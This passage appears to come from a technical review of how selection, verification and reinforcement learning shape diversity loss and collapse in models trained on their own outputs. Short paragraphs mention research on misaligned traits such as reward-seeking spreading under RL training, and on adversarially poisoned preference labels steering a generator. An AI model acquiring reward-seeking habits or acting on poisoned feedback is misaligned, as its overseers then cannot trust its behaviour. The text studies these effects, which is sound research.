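Here $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can get. The theorem is about the expected value of $e^r$, not of $r$, although the paper usually calls it the expected reward. As the number of candidates goes to infinity, the gain in this value approaches the variance of $e^r$ divided by its mean. This is a form of Fisher's fundamental theorem from genetics, in which a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness.

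Under repeated selection, the average cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, so its gains must shrink, and the variance that produces them goes to zero. If the first model gives the top-scoring outputs a positive total probability, the distribution converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs and rescaled to sum to 1. The probabilities of the three answers above converge to 0, 0.9 and 0.1.

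Outputs can still differ when the reward variance is zero. If a thousand answers tie for the highest reward, all thousand remain, in their original proportions to one another. The model ends with a single output only if that output has a higher reward than all the others. In this idealised setting, selection cannot introduce an answer that the first model had no chance of producing. A real network might produce one, because training on the selected outputs also changes how likely it is to produce related ones.

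### Mixing in reference data

Ferbach and colleagues also studied a loop in which each model trains on a mixture of picked outputs and reference data. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of picked outputs to reference data, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_t(x)\,H_K(x).$$

The first term preserves variety by giving every output a minimum probability, but it also weakens selection. With equal amounts of each kind of data, no output can fall below half its probability in the reference data. In the limit of many candidates, the probabilities of the three answers then settle at about 0.66, 0.31 and 0.03, so the poor answer remains the most common.

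Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than in the reference data. They also proved that the KL divergence from the reference data stays below $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$ if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$. That condition is strict because picked outputs must make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, which is a quarter when people choose from four pictures.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that increasing reward while bounding divergence resembles the effect of the KL penalty in RLHF. But the penalty doesn't set a comparable minimum on an output's probability. In the earlier bird example, the hoopoe almost vanished at $\beta = 0.1$, whereas if half the training data were reference data, its probability would stay at 0.005 or more. The reference data can come from humans or from the first model, but samples from the first model can't restore anything it had already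 lost.

### Amplified bias in generated images

To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. In each round, they generated 50,000 new images, used simulated choices to select 2,500 of them, and retrained the generator on that selection.

In one experiment, the reward was the probability that a separate classifier gave to "airplane". Over ten rounds, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes, as expected.

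In the other, the reward was the classifier's confidence in the class it ranked most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew increasingly unequal. When only a third of the training data was picked images and the rest was real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

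The confidence experiment is the more worrying of the two, because a filter for "quality" may look neutral but favour whatever the judge easily recognises. Ferbach and colleagues raise a similar concern about human choices. According to its documentation, one dataset of rated AI images relied mostly on raters from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds, and Ferbach and colleagues think JourneyDB probably has a similar bias.

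### Can verification prevent collapse?

A filter that keeps each output with probability $a(x)$ changes the distribution in the same way as picking from many candidates with $\log a(x)$ as the reward. Yet researchers who study such filters often reach much more optimistic conclusions. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) argues that "verification is all you need" to keep improving models with synthetic data. The paper uses "collapse" to mean that a model trained on synthetic data performs worse than the model that generated the data.

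The first experiment used a transformer that computes the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. The model's single best guess was within 1% of the true solution, and so counted as correct, 20% of the time. When beam search was used to collect 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60% of the time, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was correct only 19% of the time. The model could often produce a good answer but not reliably rank it first, and an outside verifier could supply the information needed to select it.

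Their theory considers questions with two possible answers, and a single round of training. The generator is wrong with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. The kept data then contain correct and wrong answers in the ratio $(1-p)\phi$ to $p\psi$. With unlimited data, the simple classifier in their theory learns whichever kind is in the majority, so it succeeds if

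$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

The classifier's accuracy is 100% below this breakdown point and 0% above it, because with only two possible answers, a classifier trained on mostly wrong ones learns to give the wrong answer every time.

The verifier can therefore make many mistakes, as long as it accepts correct answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones. The required ratio depends on how often the generator is wrong. If the generator is wrong 60% of the time, the verifier must accept wrong answers less than two-thirds as often as correct ones. If the generator is wrong 90% of the time, the verifier must accept them less than a ninth as often. Discarding data at random leaves the breakdown point at 0.5, the same as with no verifier.

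For the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues trained new transformers on up to 10 million generated examples. Without verification, even the models trained on 10 million did not match the generator, which had trained on only 200,000 real examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tested verifiers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model began to beat the generator when the verifier let through just over half of the wrong answers, which is a breakdown point of about 0.65.

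Feng and colleagues say that this is close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but the generator was wrong about 80% of the time at this tolerance. A less reliable verifier was therefore enough for the real network than the theory suggests. One likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so they don't form a consistent majority as wrong answers to a yes-or-no question do.

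They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, and used it to summarise all the articles. A model trained on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones outperformed the generator, and even a model trained on every human summary. This test favours verification, because the verifier relied on human summaries of all the articles and used the same measure of word overlap as the final evaluation.

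Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator but was a worse verifier. Using it to choose among the generator's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Using the generator itself worked better, though using a model to judge its own outputs has other problems.

### Diversity and accuracy are different outcomes

Ferbach and colleagues and Feng and colleagues can both be right because they measure different things. In the three-answer example, the share of good answers rises from 10% to 94% in five rounds, so the model has not collapsed in Feng and colleagues' sense. Over the same rounds, the poor answer nearly disappears, along with any others that people liked less, which is the loss of diversity that Ferbach and colleagues describe. If the reward measures accuracy, their theorem about rising reward supports the case for verification.

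The eigenvalue task couldn't have shown a loss of legitimate variety, because each matrix has only one correct set of eigenvalues. The tail of the distribution in that task consists largely of mistakes, which training is meant to remove. An article, however, has many good summaries, and scoring by word overlap with a single human summary penalises good ones that use other words. The score could therefore rise while legitimate variety fell, and Feng and colleagues did not measure variety.

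*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) compares recursive training with and without selection in a very small language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The training text is Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Without selection, rare word combinations disappear and the model has to rely on shorter contexts, so its text becomes more generic. A filter that avoids words leading to unfamiliar contexts lets the model use its full context for longer, but the text becomes more repetitive.

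In a larger example, from image generation, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of images that looked most real. The distance between generated and real images (lower is better) fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Retraining without the verifier led to severe degradation.

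However, they had to choose the top 10% separately for each digit, because otherwise the easiest digits to draw would have dominated the data. Even then, they report that the verifier rejected harder kinds of image disproportionately often, which they give as one reason the improvement stopped.

### Why the gains can stop or reverse

Yi and colleagues also studied the long-run effect of a slightly inaccurate verifier. In their theory, the task is to estimate the weights in a linear regression. The verifier uses its own estimate of the correct weights, and accepts a synthetic example only if the example is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

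Filtering initially helps because it removes examples that reflect random errors in the first estimate. But every round also moves the estimate towards the verifier's weights. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's value is 0.5 and the first estimate is −2. If each round removes a fifth of the distance to the verifier's value, the error falls from 2 to about 0.02 after seven rounds, then rises towards 0.5.

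With a stricter verifier, training reaches that same end point sooner. Only an unbiased verifier leads to the truth, and even then the number of verified examples has to keep growing for the remaining noise to vanish. This is one reason an experiment with a few rounds may be too optimistic. In a test on news summaries, Yi and colleagues ran 15 rounds with a perfect verifier and saw steady gains followed by a plateau.

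Too little data can also stop the gains. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates outputs, keeps each one with a probability equal to its reward, and trains on the kept ones. The paper proves that if every round uses the same number of kept outputs, $n_0$, the final reward has at least a 25% chance of falling short of the best possible by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n_0}$ or more. Each round adds new sampling noise, which does not shrink over the rounds if the sample size stays constant.

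If the number of samples grows from round to round, the reward can approach the optimum. In a simple case, exponential growth was found to work best. Each round of selection corrects part of the error left by earlier rounds, so early mistakes matter little by the end and it makes sense to save most of the data for the last rounds. Recursive training without selection lacks this correction, so its errors accumulate.

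Yang and colleagues tested the schedules on a diffusion model that removes noise from images. With a constant sample size, the model at first did as well as with an exponential schedule, then stopped improving and eventually got worse. Their theorem predicts the plateau but not the decline, which they attribute to overfitting.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only solutions with the correct final answer. The table shows its percentage accuracy on new problems.

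| Problems | Before training | Best constant sample size | Sample size doubling each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard difficulty | 55.6 | 64.0 | 65.7 |
| One extra clause | 35.0 | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| Two extra clauses | 15.7 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

These results are evidence that a model trained in a loop with selection can improve and then degrade, but not that its output distribution loses its tails. The rewards measured image quality and correct answers, not variety, and the simple theoretical case holds the distribution's variance constant, so its spread could not collapse. An overfitted model may well produce less varied outputs, but confirming this would require a separate measurement.

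### People who disagree

So far, everyone has shared the same reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider two groups with different tastes. For each pick, a person from the first group chooses with probability $q$ and a person from the second with probability $1-q$. In the many-candidates limit, each round multiplies an output's probability by

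$$q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_2}]},$$

where the averages are over the current model's outputs. This can keep both groups' favourites in the model. When the first group's favourites become rare, the average of $e^{r_1}$ falls, so each remaining favourite gets a bigger boost.

A simple case shows how large a minority must be to keep its favourite kind of output in the model. Suppose there are two kinds of output and two groups with opposite preferences, and each group gives its favourite a reward $\Delta$ higher than the other kind. Let $q$ be the first group's share of the picks. When that group's favourite is rare, each round multiplies its probability by about $q e^{\Delta} + (1-q)e^{-\Delta}$, so the probability grows if $q > 1/(1+e^{\Delta})$. The group therefore has to make about 27% of the picks at $\Delta = 1$, but only about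 5% at $\Delta = 3$.

Strong preferences help less when there are few candidates, because people can't pick something they don't see. In this example, if people choose from four pictures, a group that makes less than a quarter of the picks will lose its favourite, however strong its preference is.

Falahati and colleagues prove a more general version. Both kinds of output survive if the groups' favourites are distinct enough and no compromise output appeals to both groups enough to displace those favourites. As the groups' preferences move further apart, the first group's share of the outputs approaches $q$.

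Their experiment on CIFAR-10 only partly supports this. They simulated two groups that preferred different classes and measured the entropy of the generated classes with natural logarithms, so ten equally common classes would score 2.30. Entropy was 1.10 when the groups made equal numbers of picks and 0.03 with a single preference. With five equally influential preferences, it was 1.69. But when one of two groups made 30% of the picks, entropy was only 0.04. It would have been at least 0.61 if that group's favourite class had kept a 30% share, so a large minority had almost no influence on the outcome.

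*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, studies people who filter outputs one after another instead of taking turns. A model's owner chooses first, and the public chooses from what the next model produces. If both want the same things, diversity disappears faster than with either alone. If they share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the owner decides which outputs remain, and the public can only choose among those.

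The contrast arises because the loop averages people's multipliers when they take turns, but multiplies them when an output has to pass both filters. With averaging, an output can survive with one group's support. Multiplying is equivalent to using a single judge whose reward is $r_1 + r_2$, so the order of the filters would not matter. The owner's advantage in *The Alignment Game* therefore depends on the paper's assumption that each new model matches the owner's selection exactly. A commercial pipeline that requires every output to be both helpful and harmless is closer to two filters than to taking turns, so disagreement between the two criteria would not protect the variety of its outputs.

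### Careless and hostile choices

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ask what happens if a fraction $\phi$ of the choices follow a hostile reward $\tilde r$ instead of the real one. In the many-candidates limit, the average of $e^r$ changes in one round by

$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

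If the two rewards tend to favour the same outputs, their covariance is positive and the model keeps moving towards what people want. People who pick at random contribute zero covariance, so they slow selection without changing its direction. If the covariance is negative, Wei and Zhang's guarantee that the model improves no longer holds, though the model may still improve if there are few hostile users. In the three-answer example, suppose that hostile users like the poor answer as much as everyone else likes the good ones. The poor answer still vanishes if hostile users make less than about 27% of the choices, by the same calculation as for two groups that disagree.

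Targeted changes to preference labels can do more damage than random ones. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Wei and Zhang altered 20% of the labels, choosing the ones that would do the most harm. Over repeated rounds, the generator came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least, although the images did not look much worse. When they altered the same share at random, the results varied widely from run to run.

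Adding real photographs brought the class proportions closer to those of the real data, but not closer to what users preferred. Reference data can preserve variety when outputs are selected before they are reused, but it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong outputs.

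## Is reinforcement-learning fine-tuning the same process mathematically?

Recursive training on a model's own samples is a special case of reinforcement learning in which every output gets the same reward. With a constant reward, the distribution changes only by chance. When rewards differ, the updates favor outputs with higher rewards, so reinforcement learning can improve a model in ways that plain recursive training cannot. But a reward for correctness doesn't distinguish a rare correct answer from a common one, and the usual gradient can make the rare one rarer even with unlimited samples.

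### Fine-tuning on valid outputs

The argument that the two processes are the same starts from REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, published by Ronald Williams in 1992. REINFORCE samples an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters $\theta$ makes that answer more probable. It multiplies this gradient by the reward and moves the parameters in the resulting direction.

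Suppose the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, and that $N_+$ of $N$ sampled answers are valid. The invalid answers contribute nothing, so Corrêa and colleagues can write the REINFORCE estimate as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{valid}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i) \;=\; \frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\text{valid}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\right].$$

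The bracketed term is the direction of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the valid answers. The two methods therefore move the model in the same direction and differ only in step size, which is the paper's first proposition.

Their second proposition covers training data that include valid answers from an older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If these make up a share $\lambda$ of the data, each valid answer gets the weight

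$$(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)},$$

leaving aside a constant for the two models' different success rates. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer whose probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001 gets a weight of 5.5, and one that has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 gets 0.75. Old data thus push back towards whatever the model is losing, which is the benefit of accumulation in another form.

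The third proposition, that the whole procedure is a special case of REINFORCE with a binary reward, is a little too strong. The weight above is not binary, and unlike a normal reward, it depends on the policy's own probabilities. The match in direction is also exact only for the first step after sampling. If the developers keep training on the same answers, as Corrêa and colleagues did for two passes, the policy is no longer the one that produced them, which matters a great deal for rare answers.

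### The planning experiment

Corrêa and colleagues tested the procedure on Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba. They used 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (scheduling the work of robots on Mars), and Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze). The table shows the average number of tasks the model solved over three runs and the number it solved in all three runs.

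| Domain | Average solved, original model | Average solved, generation 5 | Increase | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | 196% | 5 → 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 401% | 1 → 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 196% | 9 → 60 |

Later models also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while generation 5 found many with up to 35. Most of the improvement came from keeping only the valid attempts. When Corrêa and colleagues kept the invalid attempts as well, generation 5 solved only 79 Blocksworld tasks, although it trained on 4,017 attempts instead of 356.

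They ran the loop for up to ten generations and saw no sign of collapse. But the experiment could hardly have detected the loss of rare solutions, because it counted solved tasks and kept only the shortest plan for each task in the training data. Damage could not accumulate in the weights either, because each generation was a fresh fine-tune of the original model on the valid attempts collected so far, although the paper's general description has each generation continue from the previous one.

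Corrêa and colleagues write that filtering may only delay collapse, and that it is also unclear whether long training with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms leads to collapse. They name proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual choice for RLHF, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Their equivalence can't settle the question, because it shows that two procedures share a direction but not whether training in that direction ends in collapse.

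### What happens when every output earns the same reward

If every answer earns a reward of 1, the expected REINFORCE gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) \;=\; \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

Probabilities sum to 1, so the updates towards different answers cancel on average. If a policy has two possible answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, sampling the more likely one moves the policy towards it by 0.3 units, and sampling the other moves the policy back by 0.7 units. The average movement is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$.

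*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop, which it calls iterative self-distillation, and proves that the parameters form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. The output probabilities behave the same way, up to an error on the order of the squared step size. This is the gradient version of genetic drift, where an output's expected share also stays constant.

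Variety can fall even when the average movement is zero. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected entropy falls at every step if entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of possible updates. Under that condition, a random step that concentrates the distribution reduces entropy by more than an equal step in the opposite direction increases it. For the two-answer policy, the condition holds only while the more common answer has a probability below about 0.82.

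They also tried giving every answer a reward of −1. The average gradient is still zero, even though the policy samples common answers most often and so penalises them most often. With the probabilities above, 70% of the samples move the policy slightly away from the common answer, and the other 30% move it towards that answer by more than twice as much. The theorem predicts that entropy still falls on average, through rare but large drops, and Huang and colleagues saw such drops in their experiments.

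The cancellation requires samples from the model's exact distribution. In the planning experiment, Corrêa and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours the model's more probable tokens, so repeated training shifts the model in a consistent direction even without a reward. This may explain why even unfiltered training raised the number of solved Blocksworld tasks from 52 to 79. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the gain to better formatting and instruction-following.

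### Failures and baselines

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from failed attempts, which fine-tuning on valid outputs ignores, but both methods can move the policy in the same direction on average. A constant reward contributes nothing to the gradient on average, so an algorithm can subtract any fixed number, called a baseline, from all the rewards without changing the expected gradient. If valid answers earn 1 and invalid ones earn 0, a baseline of 0.5 changes those rewards to +0.5 and −0.5, and the algorithm then also learns from invalid answers by making them less likely.

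Baselines mainly reduce noise, and therefore drift. Huang and colleagues compared reinforcement-learning runs with and without baselines. Entropy fell less in the runs with baselines, even though both kinds of run ended at similar training rewards. This is evidence that drift causes some of the loss of variety, though the methods they compared may also differ in how they weight easy and hard problems.

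GRPO goes further. For a group of answers to one prompt, it replaces each reward $R_i$ with the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\varepsilon},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Recursive training with a constant reward drifts until variety is gone, whereas GRPO with a constant reward does nothing at all.

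The same thing happens on prompts that the policy almost always answers correctly. The share of groups of eight answers that are entirely correct rises from about 3% at 65% accuracy to about two-thirds at 95% and 92% at 99%. Drift on a prompt therefore nearly stops as accuracy approaches 100%, although updates on other prompts still change the shared weights. Some developers remove such prompts in advance. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling 16 answers to each candidate question for one part of the company's training data, and discarding questions on which all 16 earned the same reward.

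### A common answer, a rare answer and a wrong answer

The differences so far favour reinforcement learning, but the analogy with model collapse still holds among answers that earn the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the usual objective with a verifiable reward is the total probability of all correct answers. A policy that always gives one correct answer therefore scores the same as one that spreads its probability over a hundred correct answers, and the training dynamics determine which one results.

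Suppose a model answers a prompt with A with probability 0.60, B with probability 0.05, and C with probability 0.35, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. Each letter can stand for a whole method of solution. The first problem is that sampling can miss B, since eight samples contain no B with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%.

A typical group without B has five As and three Cs. In a table model with one adjustable score, or logit, per answer, GRPO raises A's logit, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. B's probability then falls by about 1.2% at a step size of 0.1, because A is more common than C and the probabilities must sum to 1. If a B replaces one of the five As, B's probability rises by only about 0.3%.

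Larger groups would not save B. The exact gradient, which has no sampling noise, changes each logit $z_y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\rho\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the policy's accuracy, here 0.65. That gives +0.21 for A, +0.0175 for B and −0.2275 for C, so A's logit rises twelve times as fast as B's. An answer gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by probability. That average is rising at 0.047, so B loses probability from the first step, although it is correct and more than a third of the policy's answers are wrong.

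The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and repeated picking both follow exponential reweighting, which instead keeps A twelve times as common as B. Huang and colleagues prove the same for an ideal update that maximises reward while limiting how far the policy moves. The table compares B's probability under the two rules at the same policy accuracy.

| Accuracy | B under exponential reweighting | B under the exact gradient | A-to-B ratio under the exact gradient |
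|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (start) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 12 to 1 |
| 90% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 25 to 1 |
| 99% | 7.6% | 1.2% | 81 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | about 260 to 1 |

With the exact gradient, B's probability tends to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how fast the policy moves along this path but not the path itself, at least for one prompt and very large groups.

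### The effect of resampling

The two columns of the table differ because of how long the policy trains on each set of answers. An unlimited sample of correct answers from the starting policy would be 92.3% A and 7.7% B. If we fine-tune the policy on that fixed dataset until it stops changing, the first step is the REINFORCE step, so B's probability initially falls. But the dataset still contains 7.7% B, and once A's probability nears 92.3%, the gradient brings B's back up to 7.7%.

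An on-policy algorithm takes one step and then draws new answers from the changed policy, in which B is already rarer. The target changes with the policy, and B never recovers. So in this example the loop alone removes the rare answer, without drift, a biased verifier or a preference for A over B. The equivalence that Corrêa and colleagues proved for a single step therefore does not extend to whole training runs. Practical algorithms usually fall between the two extremes, because they take a few steps on each batch before sampling again.

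In Lochab and colleagues' analysis, the expected gap between the logits of two correct answers grows in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, so a small lead widens faster and faster as long as wrong answers remain to drive the updates. When they simulated a policy with three correct answers, the one that was most likely at the start ended up with nearly all the probability. When the answers started with equal probabilities, random drift put one ahead and GRPO's gradient then widened its lead, so drift and the gradient can work together.

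They call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of samples per prompt. In practice, a small chance of recovery remains. A correct answer with probability 0.001 still appears in about one of every 125 groups of eight samples, and it receives a positive advantage if some of the others are wrong. The table model is also a simplification, because a neural network shares its parameters among answers. An update that favours A may also help B if the two have steps in common, so a real model is unlikely to show the ratio of twelve to one.

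The example also shows why total entropy is a poor measure of this kind of loss. Huang and colleagues split a policy's entropy into three parts:

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho\,H(\pi^+) + (1-\rho)\,H(\pi^-).$$

Here $h(\rho)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the distributions among correct and wrong answers. The starting policy has an entropy of 1.19 bits. If C vanishes and A stays twelve times as common as B, the entropy falls by two-thirds, to 0.39 bits, although the correct answers are as varied as before. If B vanishes as well, the entropy falls to zero. Only $H(\pi^+)$ cleanly distinguishes these two cases, so it is the quantity to look for in experiments on diversity loss.

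### What the KL penalty can hold in place

A KL penalty changes which policy is optimal. At $\beta = 1$, with the starting policy as the reference, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.77, B 0.064 and C 0.165. B is slightly more common than at the start, though A is still twelve times as common as B. But the penalty also leaves the policy giving the wrong answer, C, about one time in six.

The penalty's effect on an answer's logit, like the reward's, is proportional to the answer's current probability, so it is weak for answers that have become rare. When an algorithm estimates the penalty from samples, a group without B also contains no direct signal to restore B. The penalty can keep a rare answer from losing more probability more reliably than it can restore what the answer has lost. Lochab and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero throughout, so their results describe training without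 this penalty.

Huang and colleagues propose penalising only changes in the distribution among correct answers, which leaves the policy free to abandon wrong ones. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, this conditional penalty preserved variety among correct answers about as well as a standard KL penalty and achieved higher accuracy.

### Predicting which behaviours spread

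If selection drives most of the change in reinforcement learning, it should be possible to predict the outcome from the rewards, which is impossible for pure drift. Reflection AI, an American company that trains open-weight models, tried this with an equation borrowed from population genetics. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that show some behaviour, $L$ its log-odds, and $g$ the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. Under GRPO,

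$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a learning constant for the training recipe. Behaviours with a positive $g$ spread, those with a negative $g$ shrink, and those with a $g$ near zero stay about as common as they were.

The company measured $\pi$ and $g$ before training from a few dozen groups of scored answers, and fitted the constant on a single run. Across 318 runs, a related equation for the reward itself predicted how much each component of the reward would rise with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based only on the best reward among several sampled answers. The behaviour equation also predicted whether unwanted behaviours, such as unnecessary formatting, would become more or less common under a changed reward. A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, but a process driven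 only by chance would not be predictable in this way.

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes selection weak for rare behaviours. At the same $g$, the log-odds of a behaviour found in 1% of answers change about 25 times more slowly than those of a behaviour found in half of answers, whereas exponential reweighting would change both equally fast. Reflection AI met this problem when training its Beam model to admit that it did not know an answer. Beam rarely did so at first, so the developers added examples, two-thirds of them abstentions, to the supervised data before reinforcement learning began.

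The equation can give the wrong prediction when the alternatives are a mixture. In the three-answer example, B's reward of 1 is higher than the average reward of 0.63 for A and C together, so the equation predicts that B will become more likely. Under the exact gradient B becomes less likely, because the alternatives include a common answer that is just as good. Forecasts of which behaviours a reward favours can therefore be good even while variety among those behaviours steadily falls.

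Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training pipelines. The paper is mainly about the spread of misaligned traits, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The loss of harmless rare outputs is a different problem, but both depend on how updates change a trait's frequency.

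An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* points to an important exception to the rule that rare behaviours disappear. In that model, a habit of reasoning about reward can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be. A plausible reason is that training on any task reinforces a strategy that is useful on all of them, while a strategy that works on only one task is reinforced only there. By the same logic, a rare proof technique that helps with many problems is more likely to survive training than an equally rare one that helps with a single problem the policy can already solve another way. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also uses a toy model to illustrate how "rich-get-richer dynamics" depend on the starting point.

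### The loops side by side

| Loop | Source of change | Outside information | What happens to a rare output | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive training with replacement | Drift, plus any bias from decoding or fitting | None beyond the prompts | It disappears by chance if each generation contains few copies | None, unless developers keep or add human data |
| Fine-tuning on valid outputs, as in the planning experiment | Selection by a validator, plus drift | The validator's verdicts | It spreads if it is the only valid kind, but the data keep just one plan per task | Earlier valid attempts and a restart from the original model |
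| Online preference training | Selection by a judge, plus drift | Human comparisons or another model's judgements | It spreads if the judge prefers it and fades if the judge likes it even slightly less | Usually a KL penalty |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Selection by a program, plus drift on prompts with mixed results | The program's checks | It can fade even when correct, if a more common answer earns the same reward | A KL penalty, which some developers switch off |

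## Does training on preferences make outputs less varied?

Preference training usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, but another training stage often removes more variety. In the most detailed recent comparison of language models, that stage was supervised fine-tuning. There is little evidence on whether the loss accumulates from round to round, as it does in model collapse. Some prompts bring missing outputs back.

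### Within one prompt and across prompts

A model may give nearly the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt, or it may answer different prompts in the same way. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained two versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. Both had supervised fine-tuning on existing summaries, and one then went through RLHF with PPO and a KL penalty. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over the posts. Across-input diversity is the variety among 500 summaries, one per post.

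Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries of a single post much more alike in both wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but much less so. They found no meaningful difference in how often summaries contradicted one another, either for a single post or across posts. They also found no clear loss of variety in early tests on models that follow general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better.

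Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across posts, the picked summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's, so they conclude that the reward model alone does not explain PPO's loss of variety across posts. The comparison slightly favors best-of-16, because that method can raise the probability of any summary at most sixteenfold, while PPO has no such limit.

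### The random number 97

Many people came to associate RLHF with mode collapse through Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). The post described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The newer model put far more probability on 97 than on other numbers. It also answered "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same words every time, and when the post's author rewrote part of the answer, the model's continuation often ended with the same sentence as before.

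The author originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, but trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model. OpenAI had also used PPO in its earlier InstructGPT research. The author added a correction and apologised for helping to spread the mistake.

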